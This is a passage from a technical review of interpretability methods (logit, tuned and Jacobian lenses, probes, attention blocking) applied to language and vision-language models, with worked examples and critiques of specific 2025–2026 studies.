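The lens only detects information that lies along directions the unembedding uses. Suppose a hidden state at an early layer is (0, 0, s), where s is +1 if the answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The two unembedding rows differ by (0.4, −0.6, 0), as in the earlier two-token example. Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives a log-probability difference of zero for both answers, while a linear probe on the third coordinate is always right. If a later layer adds 2s to the first coordinate, the lens reading jumps to +0.8 or −0.8. The later layer only copied the answer into a direction the unembedding uses, but the jump makes it look as though that layer worked out the answer.

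Belrose and colleagues found that the severity of this problem varies widely between models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. They also found that the pattern of variation in the hidden states differs more between layers that are further apart. A few coordinates with very large values worsen the problem because they appear at some layers and not at others.

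The lens is also biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's real output. They then compared the two averages using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-probability lost by using one distribution in place of the other. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The divergence between the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

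A bias of that size makes it harder to tell at which layer a model's prediction forms. If the lens underestimates a word's log-probability at layer 10 in every text, the measured value will rise after layer 10 whatever the prompt. Taking the difference between two candidate answers removes only the bias they share. A researcher can check for the rest by measuring the same difference on unrelated prompts.

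High readings in early layers can also mislead. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lexical Reference Frames* that the logit lens, applied before this model's first layer, returns the input token at most positions. This almost never happens in OLMo3-7B, which uses separate matrices.

### The tuned lens

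Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to translate each hidden state before decoding it:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ form the *translator* for layer ℓ. They are trained to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's prediction, while the model and its unembedding stay fixed. Each translator starts as the identity, so the lens is initially a plain logit lens, and is trained for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each.

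The tuned lens requires training, but not the researcher's labels. It is trained to match the model's final prediction, right or wrong, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about the task that the model never learned. In the example with the hidden third coordinate, the translator would learn to copy that coordinate into the first, and the lens would then show the answer at the early layer. For two tokens, ignoring normalisation, the tuned lens is still a linear probe, with weights A_ℓᵀ(u_a − u_b) learned from general text.

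One could also train a new unembedding for every layer, much as Alain and Bengio trained a new classifier for every layer of an image network. For the smallest GPT-2, this would mean training about 39 million parameters per layer instead of the 0.6 million in a translator. Belrose and colleagues report that this takes far more training and often ends with worse predictions. A new unembedding should be at least roughly as flexible as a translator, so the worse predictions probably come from incomplete training. The guarantee for the fitted probe likewise holds only if the fit reaches its optimum.

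The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and it predicted the next token better in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. A translator also still works after moderate changes to the model. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and a translator trained on LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna itself. It was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text on one dataset, and not significantly worse on another.

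The correction does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open model can be used to explain a closed model's outputs, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign of a significant change. The check was exploratory and used a single random seed.

A more serious worry is that the translator may predict the model's answer from information the model doesn't use. Suppose no later layer uses the third coordinate: the model works out the answer from other words in the text, and the coordinate happens to agree with that answer in the training data. The tuned lens will still learn to predict the answer from the coordinate, because doing so lowers its loss. Belrose and colleagues partly address this with a causal test. They identified the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, removed them from the model's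 hidden states, and found that these directions tended to affect the model's output disproportionately. The test shows that the lens mostly relies on features the model also uses, but not that every reading reflects such a feature.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues made a similar objection in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues argued that the tuned lens rests on correlation. On prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to skip that step and give the final answer. Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, is based on how the final hidden states would change if the intermediate state changed slightly.

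A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j gives how much coordinate i of a final state changes per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier state. Through attention, a change at position t can also affect the final states at later positions t′. The lens adds up these effects and averages them over positions and over a body of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

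Here L is the last layer. The reading is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where W_U is the unembedding. When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Fitting the matrices J_ℓ takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass per hidden-state coordinate for each prompt, but it is done only once per model. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts, and Petrowitsch and colleagues over 300 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens.

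In the example where a later layer adds 2s to the first coordinate, the Jacobian has a 2 in the first row and third column. Multiplying (0, 0, s) by the Jacobian gives (2s, 0, s), and the lens shows the ±0.8 difference that would appear at the output. If no later layer uses the third coordinate, that entry is zero and so is the lens's reading, even if the coordinate predicts the answer perfectly, whereas the tuned lens gives a misleading reading in this case.

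The Jacobian lens's sum, however, includes later positions, so a token can score highly because the state makes it more likely several words later. Its log-probabilities are therefore not forecasts of the next token. Barez and colleagues describe the lens as measuring how a state influences the model's outputs, whereas the other two lenses estimate which token comes next. Barez and colleagues add that the Jacobian lens works best within a limited range of layers and, like the others, reads mostly one token at a time.

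*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, excludes the last layer from its analysis because the two formulas coincide there. It also refits its main lens for the Gemma model, because the published lens was fitted to a version without instruction training.

An informal test on GPT-2 found no benefit from the new Jacobian lens over the logit lens. For 60 prompts, the tester recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that the model ranked first in its final output. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, its typical rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43. The tester fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 passages, but refitting it on 150 barely changed the results. Skipping more positions at the start of each passage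 improved its average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still much worse than the logit lens's.

The tester also compared predictions for tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage, but the lens lost there too. A version that kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ produced nine different top tokens across all the prompts, all filler such as commas. It appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers because a lens can get a good average rank by predicting common tokens.

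The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so it is hard to beat there. Gu and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens, fitted on 100 prompts, on two more recent models and measured the average KL divergence from the model's output. The Jacobian lens reduced the divergence from 29.1 nats to 7.5 in SmolLM3-3B but increased it from 5.7 to 6.2 in OLMo3-7B. These tests show that the Jacobian lens is not a generally better way to estimate the model's output from a middle layer. They don't test its main claimed advantage, which is that it displays intermediate steps that don't appear in the model's output.

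### Why one map per layer falls short

All three lenses apply a single map to every state at a given layer. Gu and colleagues argue that this limits the lenses, however well the map is fitted, because the way later layers process a state depends on the preceding text. The same hidden direction may make "Paris" more likely after one passage and have little effect after another.

The *lexical readout* of a token at a given state is the direction in which a small change to the state would raise that token's logit fastest relative to the average logit. It is a row of the true Jacobian for that text, not of an average over many texts. In OLMo3-7B, after layer 16 of 32, the logit lens's direction for a token was on average 75 degrees away from this readout, and the Jacobian lens's was 77 degrees away, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Four layers before the output, both were still at least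 41 degrees away.

A token's readouts differ between contexts, which limits how closely any fixed direction can match them. If its readouts in two contexts are perpendicular, the best fixed direction lies halfway between them, 45 degrees from each. For four mutually perpendicular readouts, the best direction is 60 degrees from each. In general, if κ is the average cosine between a token's readouts in different contexts, no fixed direction can have an average cosine above √κ with them. At mid-depth this ceiling was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B. A cosine of 0.35 is an angle of about 70 degrees, so the logit lens in OLMo3-7B was already close to the best that any fixed direction could do there.

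The Jacobian varies more between contexts at earlier layers because more attention and nonlinear processing remain. Even using the right Jacobian for each text would not be enough. When Gu and colleagues multiplied each state by its own exact readout, the result barely correlated with the token's actual logit, at 0.10 and 0.02 in the two models. The readout gives the slope of the logit at that state, but the later layers are so nonlinear that the slope is a poor guide to the logit's value.

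Their alternative, the *lexical reference frame*, runs the state through the model's own remaining layers and limits how often it can draw on other positions. At order 0 it cannot draw on them at all, and a typical attention output, estimated from ordinary text, is used instead. At order 1 the state attends to the preceding text, but the preceding positions do not attend to one another. On average, order 0 differed from the model's output by 0.87 and 0.93 nats, and order 1 by 0.16 and 0.15.

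These figures need careful interpretation because the method outperforms a lens partly by carrying out computation that the lens leaves out. At unlimited order, the method is the model itself, so every layer gives the same reading. At order 1, even the initial word vectors, before any layer has run, yield the model's top token 42% and 39% of the time. The last word's vector can't contain that much information about the next word by itself. Gu and colleagues recognise that a useful reading has to leave out some of the remaining computation. Closeness to the final output is therefore a poor measure of what a hidden state contains.

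The frames are better suited to measuring how much a state matters to the rest of the network. When Gu and colleagues replaced the state at one position with a real state from another position at the same layer, the difference between the two order-1 readings had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 with the change in the output. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.16 for the logit lens, and 0.28 and 0.24 for the Jacobian lens.

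*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that any feature a transformer reads through a linear map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. But the proof assumes that one fixed set of weights recovers the feature in all contexts, which is already most of the conclusion. The assumption is natural at the last layer, where the linear map is the unembedding. In the middle layers, some features may well have a fixed direction while their effect on the next token varies with the text, so both papers can be right.

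A linear probe can miss information that a model's own output classifier uses, if that classifier is nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear classifier in place of the unembedding. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In other runs, where the network happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

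### Comparing layers with human readers

A layer's predictions can also be useful even when they differ from the model's final output. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) used them to revisit a puzzle about human reading times. People read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers estimate how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*, the negative of its log-probability under a language model. Larger models predict text better, yet in earlier work their surprisals fit human reading times less well than those of small models.

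Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens to compute surprisal at every layer of 21 models, ranging from 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and repeated the analysis with tuned lenses for 14 of them. They then used regression to predict human measurements from a word's length, its frequency, and the surprisal of that word and the two before it. The score is how much the regression's log-likelihood increases when the current word's surprisal is included. This log-likelihood is for reading times, whereas the lens gives log-probabilities for words.

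The human data came from several tasks. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. Gaze duration is how long the eyes first rest on a word. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives the average score, multiplied by 1,000, for the first and last fifths of the layers.

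| Human measure (dataset) | Logit lens, first fifth | Logit lens, last fifth | Tuned lens, first fifth | Tuned lens, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading (Natural Stories) | 23.59 | 7.11 | 16.88 | 6.32 |
| Gaze duration (ZuCo) | 34.84 | 9.75 | 30.48 | 8.77 |
| Maze (Natural Stories) | 1.63 | 31.81 | 9.70 | 39.63 |
| N400 (UCL) | 57.45 | 32.26 | 11.31 | 37.11 |

Early layers fitted the faster measures better, and later layers fitted the Maze task and most N400 data better. In the larger models, typically around 80% of the internal layers fitted reading behaviour better than any final layer in the same model family. When models were compared at their best layers, larger ones mostly did as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze data from Natural Stories. In a further test on eye movements in 13 languages, the best layer came before the last in 55 of 66 settings,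 but it tended to be deeper than in the English data.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble readers with limited memory. Surprisal from early layers correlated more with that of a simple model that uses only the previous word, while surprisal from late layers correlated more with that of the largest model in the study. This is plausible, but the logit lens is least reliable at early layers, so some of the fit may come from its distortions. The tuned lens preserved the overall pattern, which counts against that explanation for most of the data. The exception was the N400 responses in the UCL dataset, where switching to the tuned lens moved the best fit from the first fifth of the layers to the last fifth.

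### Tasks without a short list of answers

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used both kinds of readout to find where bad training data alters a model. It fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation from English to French. In some versions of the data, 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples had wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical errors. Wrong answers did by far the most damage. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2, while the same rate of typing errors lowered it by less than half a point.

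For sentiment, the study trained a linear probe at each layer and recorded its accuracy. For the other two tasks, it used the logit lens, and the score was the *mean reciprocal rank* of the first correct token, an average in which first place counts as 1, second place as 1/2, third place as 1/3, and so on. This score uses the token's rank rather than its log-probability, so it discards much of what the lens measures. A correct token in second place scores 0.5 whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.02, a difference of about 3 nats in log-probability. A fall from 100th to 1,000th place changes the score by less than 0.01.

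The early layers scored close to zero on question answering and translation, and the study concluded that they hold no task-specific information. The logit lens can't show this, because scores would also be near zero if the information were present in a form that the unembedding does not decode. Reciprocal rank would also hide a gradual improvement. The sentiment curves can't resolve the question either, because a trained probe and an untrained lens would give different curves even on the same task.

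The finding that noise mostly alters later layers has better support. The study also used CKA, the similarity measure that Usama and Chang used, to compare the hidden states of models trained on clean and noisy data. This comparison does not depend on the unembedding, and it showed that the early layers generally stayed very similar. One could train a tuned lens on each clean model and apply it to the noisy versions to learn what those layers contain about an answer. The transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna suggests this would work.

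## Changing the prompt or the image in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a *visual token*. A language model then processes the visual tokens followed by the words of the question, and produces the answer from the hidden state at the last position. Researchers can change either the picture or the question while holding the other fixed, and compare the hidden states layer by layer.

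### Dog breeds under one question

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, kept the images the same and changed the question. To train their probes, they gave LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, photographs of dogs from ImageNet, always with the question "Does this image show an animal? The answer must be always yes or no." At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the breed from the hidden state at the last position. Because the question was the same for every breed, the probes couldn't learn the breed from its wording. Yu and Lee chose breeds over broad categories because a probe that only had to distinguish animals from other things might be too robust to reflect small changes in the hidden states.

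They then tested the same probes, without retraining, on other photographs of the same breeds with three kinds of altered question:

- changed wording, with "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show"
- a changed concept, with "plane" for "animal", so that the right answer becomes "no"
- a changed answer format, with 1 and 0 in place of yes and no

For each test, Yu and Lee kept only the photographs for which the model answered the original question with a confident "yes" and gave the expected answer to the altered question. A drop in probe accuracy therefore could not come from the model failing the task. This filtering discarded so many images that they moved 300 photographs per breed from ImageNet's training set into their test set to have enough left.

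A probe was trained to identify breed, and its accuracy hardly depended on the question in layers 1 to 4. From layer 5 accuracy became sensitive to wording, and at layer 13 changing "show" to "feature" lowered it by about 40%. Accuracy under changed wording recovered from around layer 14 and came close to accuracy under the original question in the deeper layers. With "plane" it stayed low, and with 1 and 0 it rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell again.

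Yu and Lee divide the network into four stages on this basis. They find the same stages at different depths in Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model built on a different language model.

| Claimed stage | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL | Pattern behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 | Accuracy is stable when the wording changes |
| Lexical integration | 5–11 | 2–10 | Accuracy falls when the wording changes |
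| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 | Accuracy rises under the changed answer format |
| Answer formatting | 16 onward | 21–28 | Accuracy recovers unless the expected answer changes |

The stage boundaries are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, the lexical stage of LLaVA-1.5 runs to layer 13 and overlaps with the reasoning stage. A third model, LLaVA-Next, closely matched LLaVA-1.5 despite having four times as many visual tokens, different tuning data and a language model trained on different text. Yu and Lee conclude that the language model's architecture determines the depth of each stage. This conclusion rests on only one model from outside the LLaVA family, Qwen2-VL, which differs from the LLaVA models in several ways besides its language model's architecture.

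### Accuracy can fall without any loss of information

The probes' training data contained only one question, so nothing in training discouraged weights that respond to the question's wording. Suppose the hidden state at some layer has two coordinates, (b, q). The first is +1 for a beagle and −1 for a boxer. The second depends only on the question and equals 1 for the original wording and 4 when the verb is "feature". A probe computes the score

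2b − q + 1

and classifies the dog as a beagle if the score is positive. Under the original question the score is 2b, and every dog is classified correctly. With "feature" it becomes 2b − 3, which is −1 for beagles and −5 for boxers. The probe now classifies every dog as a boxer, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, though the first coordinate gives the breed as clearly as before. A probe with the score 2b would have been immune to the change, but the two probes fit the training data equally well.

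The new verb may have caused the 40% drop at layer 13 in this way, by adding roughly the same vector to every state. It could also have moved the breed information into other directions, or the information could be absent from the last position at that layer. Yu and Lee don't claim that it is absent, but they take the drop as a sign that the layer is aligning visual features with the words of the prompt. The drop alone doesn't show this, because accuracy also collapses in the example, where breed and wording occupy separate coordinates and nothing combines them.

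Retraining the probe on each altered question would help explain the 40% figure. If a new probe trained on the "feature" question matched the original accuracy, the breed would still be linearly decodable at layer 13, and the 40% would only measure how badly the old probe transfers. If the new probe also did poorly, the change of verb would have made the breed harder to decode. An easier check, which needs no labels, is to subtract from each state the average state for its question and apply the old probe again. This corrects for a constant shift in the states, but not for a change in the directions that encode the breed.

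Neither check tests whether a layer integrates the picture and the question. Let h(x, q) be the layer's state after picture x and question q. If the difference h(x, q′) − h(x, q) is the same for every picture, the picture and the wording contribute separately to the state. The layer combines them only if the effect of the wording depends on the picture.

Because accuracy recovers in deeper layers, breed information is probably not lost at layer 13, although attention can copy it from the visual tokens to the last position again at any later layer. The recovery also weakens the case for a reasoning stage. Yu and Lee attribute the rise between layers 12 and 15 under the changed format to the reasoning that the two questions share. But the new format also changes the wording, and accuracy under a changed verb starts to rise at nearly the same depth, so the two rises may be the same recovery.

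The claim about the last stage has better support. In deep layers, changing the verb hardly affects accuracy, but changing the expected answer lowers it, whether from yes to no or from a word to a digit. We would expect this if the state at the last position increasingly encodes the token the model is about to produce.

### What log-probabilities would show in this design

In Yu and Lee's design, replacing the probe with the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" at the output would provide almost no new information. The filter keeps only photographs with the expected answer, so this difference is always positive under the original question and always negative under the "plane" question. The probe measures what the state contains about the dog, but the sign of the difference can't distinguish a beagle from a boxer, because the right answer is the same for both.

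The same difference would be more useful at intermediate layers, computed through the logit lens, because it could test the later stages directly. A researcher could find the layer at which "no" overtakes "yes" under the "plane" question, and could follow two differences under the changed format, "yes" against "no" and "1" against "0". If "yes" rose first and "1" replaced it a few layers later, the model would have decided on the answer before choosing its format. The breed probes can't show this, because the decision is the same for every photograph within a condition.

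The difference between the answers' log-probabilities would be a safer measure here than either log-probability alone. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), a study of text-only models, compared a minimal prompt with one that included instructions. For the base version of LLaMA 3.1, on a task of classifying reviews, the instructions raised the value for the label "negative" from 0.006 to 0.228 and for "positive" from 0.019 to 0.298. The paper calls these values logits, but they look like probabilities. If they are, each label's log-probability rose by around 3 nats, mostly because the model had become more likely to produce either label.

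To measure breed with log-probabilities, one would have to change the question and compare the probabilities of the breed names.

No published study appears to have repeated Yu and Lee's design with log-probabilities in place of the probes, or to have extended it to models larger than 8 billion parameters. The closest comparison of the two readouts is in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026). They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures from each benchmark and measured how accurately a trained logistic probe and the logit lens chose the answer from the last position's hidden state at every layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Yu and Lee studied, the probe levelled off near layer 14, at about the accuracy of the full model, and the logit lens improved at later layers. Two other models showed the same order, with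 the probe levelling off near layers 16 and 20.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a sharper version of this pattern in a model that also handles sound. A linear probe for emotion reached 95% of its best score at layer 20. Under the logit lens, the median rank of the correct emotion word was in the tens of thousands up to layer 22, then rose to the top two at layer 23. Both studies suggest that a log-probability version of Yu and Lee's experiment would find the answer at a later layer than a probe would. However, they score the lens by accuracy and rank, not log-probability.

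Palacios and colleagues also separated the content of a picture from the answer token, which is impossible with the dog-breed design. They used pictures from ten classes and reassigned the answer letters for every picture, so "dog" might be A in one question and B in the next. Then they measured what share of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. In LLaVA-1.5-7B this share peaked at 0.9 in layer 12 and fell below 0.4 in later layers, as the states regrouped by answer letter. This result agrees with Yu and Lee about the late layers, and because the method uses no trained probe, the drop can't come from a probe failing to transfer. A linear probe might still find the class in the late layers, though, because nearest neighbours reflect the largest differences between states and the class may be encoded in smaller ones.

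### Building a probe from the model's answers

The most direct attempt to do without trained probes comes from de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*. They treat the language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, and approximate it by a linear function of the picture:

1. Choose a question, such as which word best describes the colour of an object.
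2. For a few pictures, compute how the hidden state that produces the answer would change if the object's average visual token v changed slightly. This gives a matrix of sensitivities, as in the Jacobian lens.
3. Average the matrices to get J, and the tokens to get v₀.
4. Score each answer t as u_t · J(v − v₀), where u_t is the answer's row of the unembedding.

For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores is (u_yes − u_no) · J(v − v₀), which is a linear probe on the visual tokens. This probe doesn't require labeled images.

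With 16 example images, the method picked the correct colour out of four 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a trained linear probe and 90.0% for the model's actual answers. For object names, the trained probe did best at 86.8%, followed by the model at 82.3% and the new method at 78.7%. A dog's breed is more like an object name than a colour, so a trained probe may well remain the better tool for Yu and Lee's question.

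The scores are no longer the model's log-probabilities. A full linear approximation would include a constant term for each answer, but de Senneville and colleagues set these terms to zero because they outweighed everything else. The constants made "blue" about 33 times as probable as "red", a difference of 3.5 nats, before the image was taken into account. The method also can't show at which layer anything happens, because it is applied to the visual tokens that enter the language model.

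*Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) studies labels on an ordered scale in multimodal models. Linear probes recover these labels from the hidden states, but the unembedding rows for the digits expose them only weakly. The paper's method, which is between a probe and a lens, transforms each intermediate-layer state with a trained matrix before applying those rows. It resembles the tuned lens, but it is trained to predict the correct label instead of the model's own output. The trained part of the matrix has a limited rank. If that rank is at least the number of digits, and the digit rows are linearly independent, the transformed readout can reproduce any linear probe, so a high score would not show that the model's own answer directions contain the label.

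### When the picture reaches the last position

In a transformer, attention is the only route by which information moves from one position to another. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), blocked this route selectively. To stop the question from drawing on the picture at some layer, they set the attention scores from the question's positions to the visual tokens to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives those tokens a weight of zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer at the output:

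change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

where p₁ is the probability before blocking and p₂ the probability after. For a single question, a fall of 60% is a loss of 0.92 nats of log-probability, and a fall of 30% a loss of 0.36. (*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) scores interventions on another model directly by the loss of log-probability.)

The test set had about 5,500 questions of six types, such as whether a door is wood or metal, and the analysis used only questions that the model answered correctly. Most of the reported figures are for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers:

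- Blocking the last position from the visual tokens made little difference, except for a slight effect on one type of question.
- Blocking the last position from the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers.
- Blocking the question from the visual tokens lowered it by about 60% on average around layers 0 to 4, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six types.

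In the last experiment, the drop around layers 0 to 4 came mostly from the parts of the picture that the question did not mention, while the drop around layer 10 came mostly from the objects that it did mention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's positions first take in information from the whole picture and then from the relevant details, and that in the middle layers the combined information moves to the last position.

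Zhang and colleagues' layers 0 to 4 overlap with Yu and Lee's grounding stage at layers 1 to 4, but the two findings concern different positions. Yu and Lee read breed from the last position, while Zhang and colleagues find that the visual information that determines the answer reaches that position only later, through the question. The two accounts are compatible if the early breed information at the last position is decodable but not used. This is plausible because the last position can already attend to the visual tokens in the very first layer, and a rough average of them might be enough to identify a breed. One could test this by blocking attention from the last position to the visual tokens and retraining the breed probes. If early probe accuracy then collapsed while the model's answers stayed the same, grounding at the last position would be a by-product that the model doesn't use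 to answer.

The lexical stage fits better. The last position can't respond to a changed verb until information from the question has reached it. Layer numbers don't correspond exactly between a model with 40 layers and one with 32. Blocking nine layers at once also makes every boundary imprecise, because a window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8.

Palacios and colleagues tested the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model Yu and Lee used, more directly. They made the visual tokens skip the first six layers and blocked the text from attending to those tokens there. Average performance on six benchmarks stayed above 90% of normal, on a scale where 0 is performance without the picture. The model can therefore mostly answer without whatever the first four layers do with the picture. Removing layers around layer 8 reduced performance the most.

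This is hard to reconcile with the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues found at a similar depth. The choice of score may partly explain the difference, because an answer whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36 can still be the most likely one, in which case accuracy wouldn't change. The models also differ in size, and Zhang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version transfers less information from the unmentioned parts of the picture in the early layers.

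*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) reports that every model it examined has a layer, called the Visual Integration Point, where visual information begins to take effect. The paper criticizes tests that compare only inputs and outputs, because they can't locate this layer. Zhang and colleagues also score only the output, but they can locate an effect because they intervene at chosen layers.

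They also used the logit lens to track the answer at the last position. In the middle layers, the probability of the lower-case answer ("wood") rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It then fell back towards zero, while the probability of the capitalised form ("Wood") rose after about layer 20. A researcher who tracked only the capitalised token would have concluded that the answer emerged several layers later than it did. This switch is also the closest parallel to Yu and Lee's formatting stage, which begins at about the same relative depth, halfway through the network.

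### Pictures that contradict a familiar count

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, changed the picture while keeping the question the same. They used VLMBias, a dataset with edited images such as an ostrich with three legs. Models tend to answer two, the usual number, when asked how many legs the animal has. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden states nevertheless contain the true count.

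The experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The probes are small nonlinear networks, with hidden layers of 128 and 32 units, that assign a probability to each count from 1 to 9 given the model's state at the last position. The training data were ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly, 19,753 of them for the smaller Qwen model.

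When Qwen gave the familiar count for an edited picture, the probe often assigned the true count a probability above 50% at an intermediate layer, then switched to the familiar count for the remaining layers. This happened in 49.8% of such cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues counted only layers at which the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs.

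This probability comes from a trained probe, not from the language model, and the difficulty with Yu and Lee's probes applies here too. The probes were trained on ordinary photographs and one form of question but tested on edited pictures and other questions. The 90% requirement refers to the ordinary photographs. In addition, a case qualifies if the probability of the true count passes 50% at any one of many layers, which gives stray readings many chances to pass. It would help to know how often a count that is neither true nor familiar passes the same threshold.

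In every training example, the true count matched the model's answer, so a probe could have learned to detect either. The two differ on the edited pictures, so a probe output that matches the true count can't simply be an early reading of the model's eventual answer, which strengthens the result. In the last layers, the return of the familiar count is expected, because the state there has to produce that answer.

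### The matched-image test

A probe reading on a single picture doesn't show whether the edit influenced the answer, so Zhou and colleagues compared 197 matched pairs. Each pair had a normal and an edited version of the same picture, with the same question. The smaller Qwen model counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

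For each pair they computed two changes:

u = s(edited) − s(normal)
M = t(edited) − t(normal)

Here, s is the probe's logit for the true count minus its logit for the familiar count, and t is the corresponding log-probability difference in the model's own output. Comparing pairs also helps with the transfer problem. If an unfamiliar question adds a constant vector to every state, a linear probe's score shifts by the same amount for both pictures, so the shift cancels in u. With a nonlinear probe, the shift cancels only approximately.

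Zhou and colleagues then used regression to predict M from u at each layer, with a separate intercept for each topic. For the smaller Qwen model, a one-standard-deviation increase in u averaged over layers 12 to 23 went with an increase of only 0.123 in M. For layers 24 to 35, the increase was 0.876, or 0.909 with a reworded question. The other two models showed the same late rise, starting 59% and 77% of the way through the network, compared with 71% for the smaller Qwen model. Some rise is inevitable because the final state fully determines the output and the probe at that layer is trained on the same nine answers.

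A causal test on the smaller Qwen model is more informative. Zhou and colleagues used activation patching to copy the last position's state from the run on the edited picture into the run on the normal one. They did this one layer at a time and measured the change in t. The replacement had little effect through the middle layers. The average change was 0.067 after layer 26 and 0.223 after layer 27, and almost all of that increase came from the attention step in layer 27. The average change after the final layer was 0.301.

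Replacing the final state reproduces the output for the edited picture exactly, so the full average effect of the edit is 0.301, which multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only 1.35. Replacing states before layer 27 produces about a fifth of that effect, and replacing them after layer 27 produces about three quarters.

Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the true count in its middle layers but that the count influences the answer only in later layers. The experiment supports this interpretation for the last position, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the network, because every other position kept its state from the normal picture and later attention steps could still use those states. The jump at an attention step suggests that much of the information about the edit that affects the answer arrives from other positions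 at layer 27. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, who found that the last position depends mainly on the question's positions. The count that the probes decode at the last position in earlier layers may therefore be a copy with little effect of its own, and the same may be true of the early breed information in LLaVA.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until outlines were indistinguishable, and counted the answers that never changed. On average, 32.2% of answers stayed the same for the smaller Qwen model, 28.7% for the larger one and 48.1% for LLaVA. On RePOPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present, blurring reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct.

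The 93.3% only shows that the answers that survived blurring were about as accurate as the rest to begin with, because an answer that never changes is exactly as correct on the blurred image as on the clear one. A model that answered "no" whenever the image was too blurred to use would also keep all its original "no" answers, and most of them would be right. Measuring the log-probability difference between "yes" and "no" at each level of blur could help show whether the model had been using the detail that blurring removes. If it had, the difference should shrink or drift towards a default value as the detail disappears, even where the answer stays the same; otherwise, it should barely change.

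## Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

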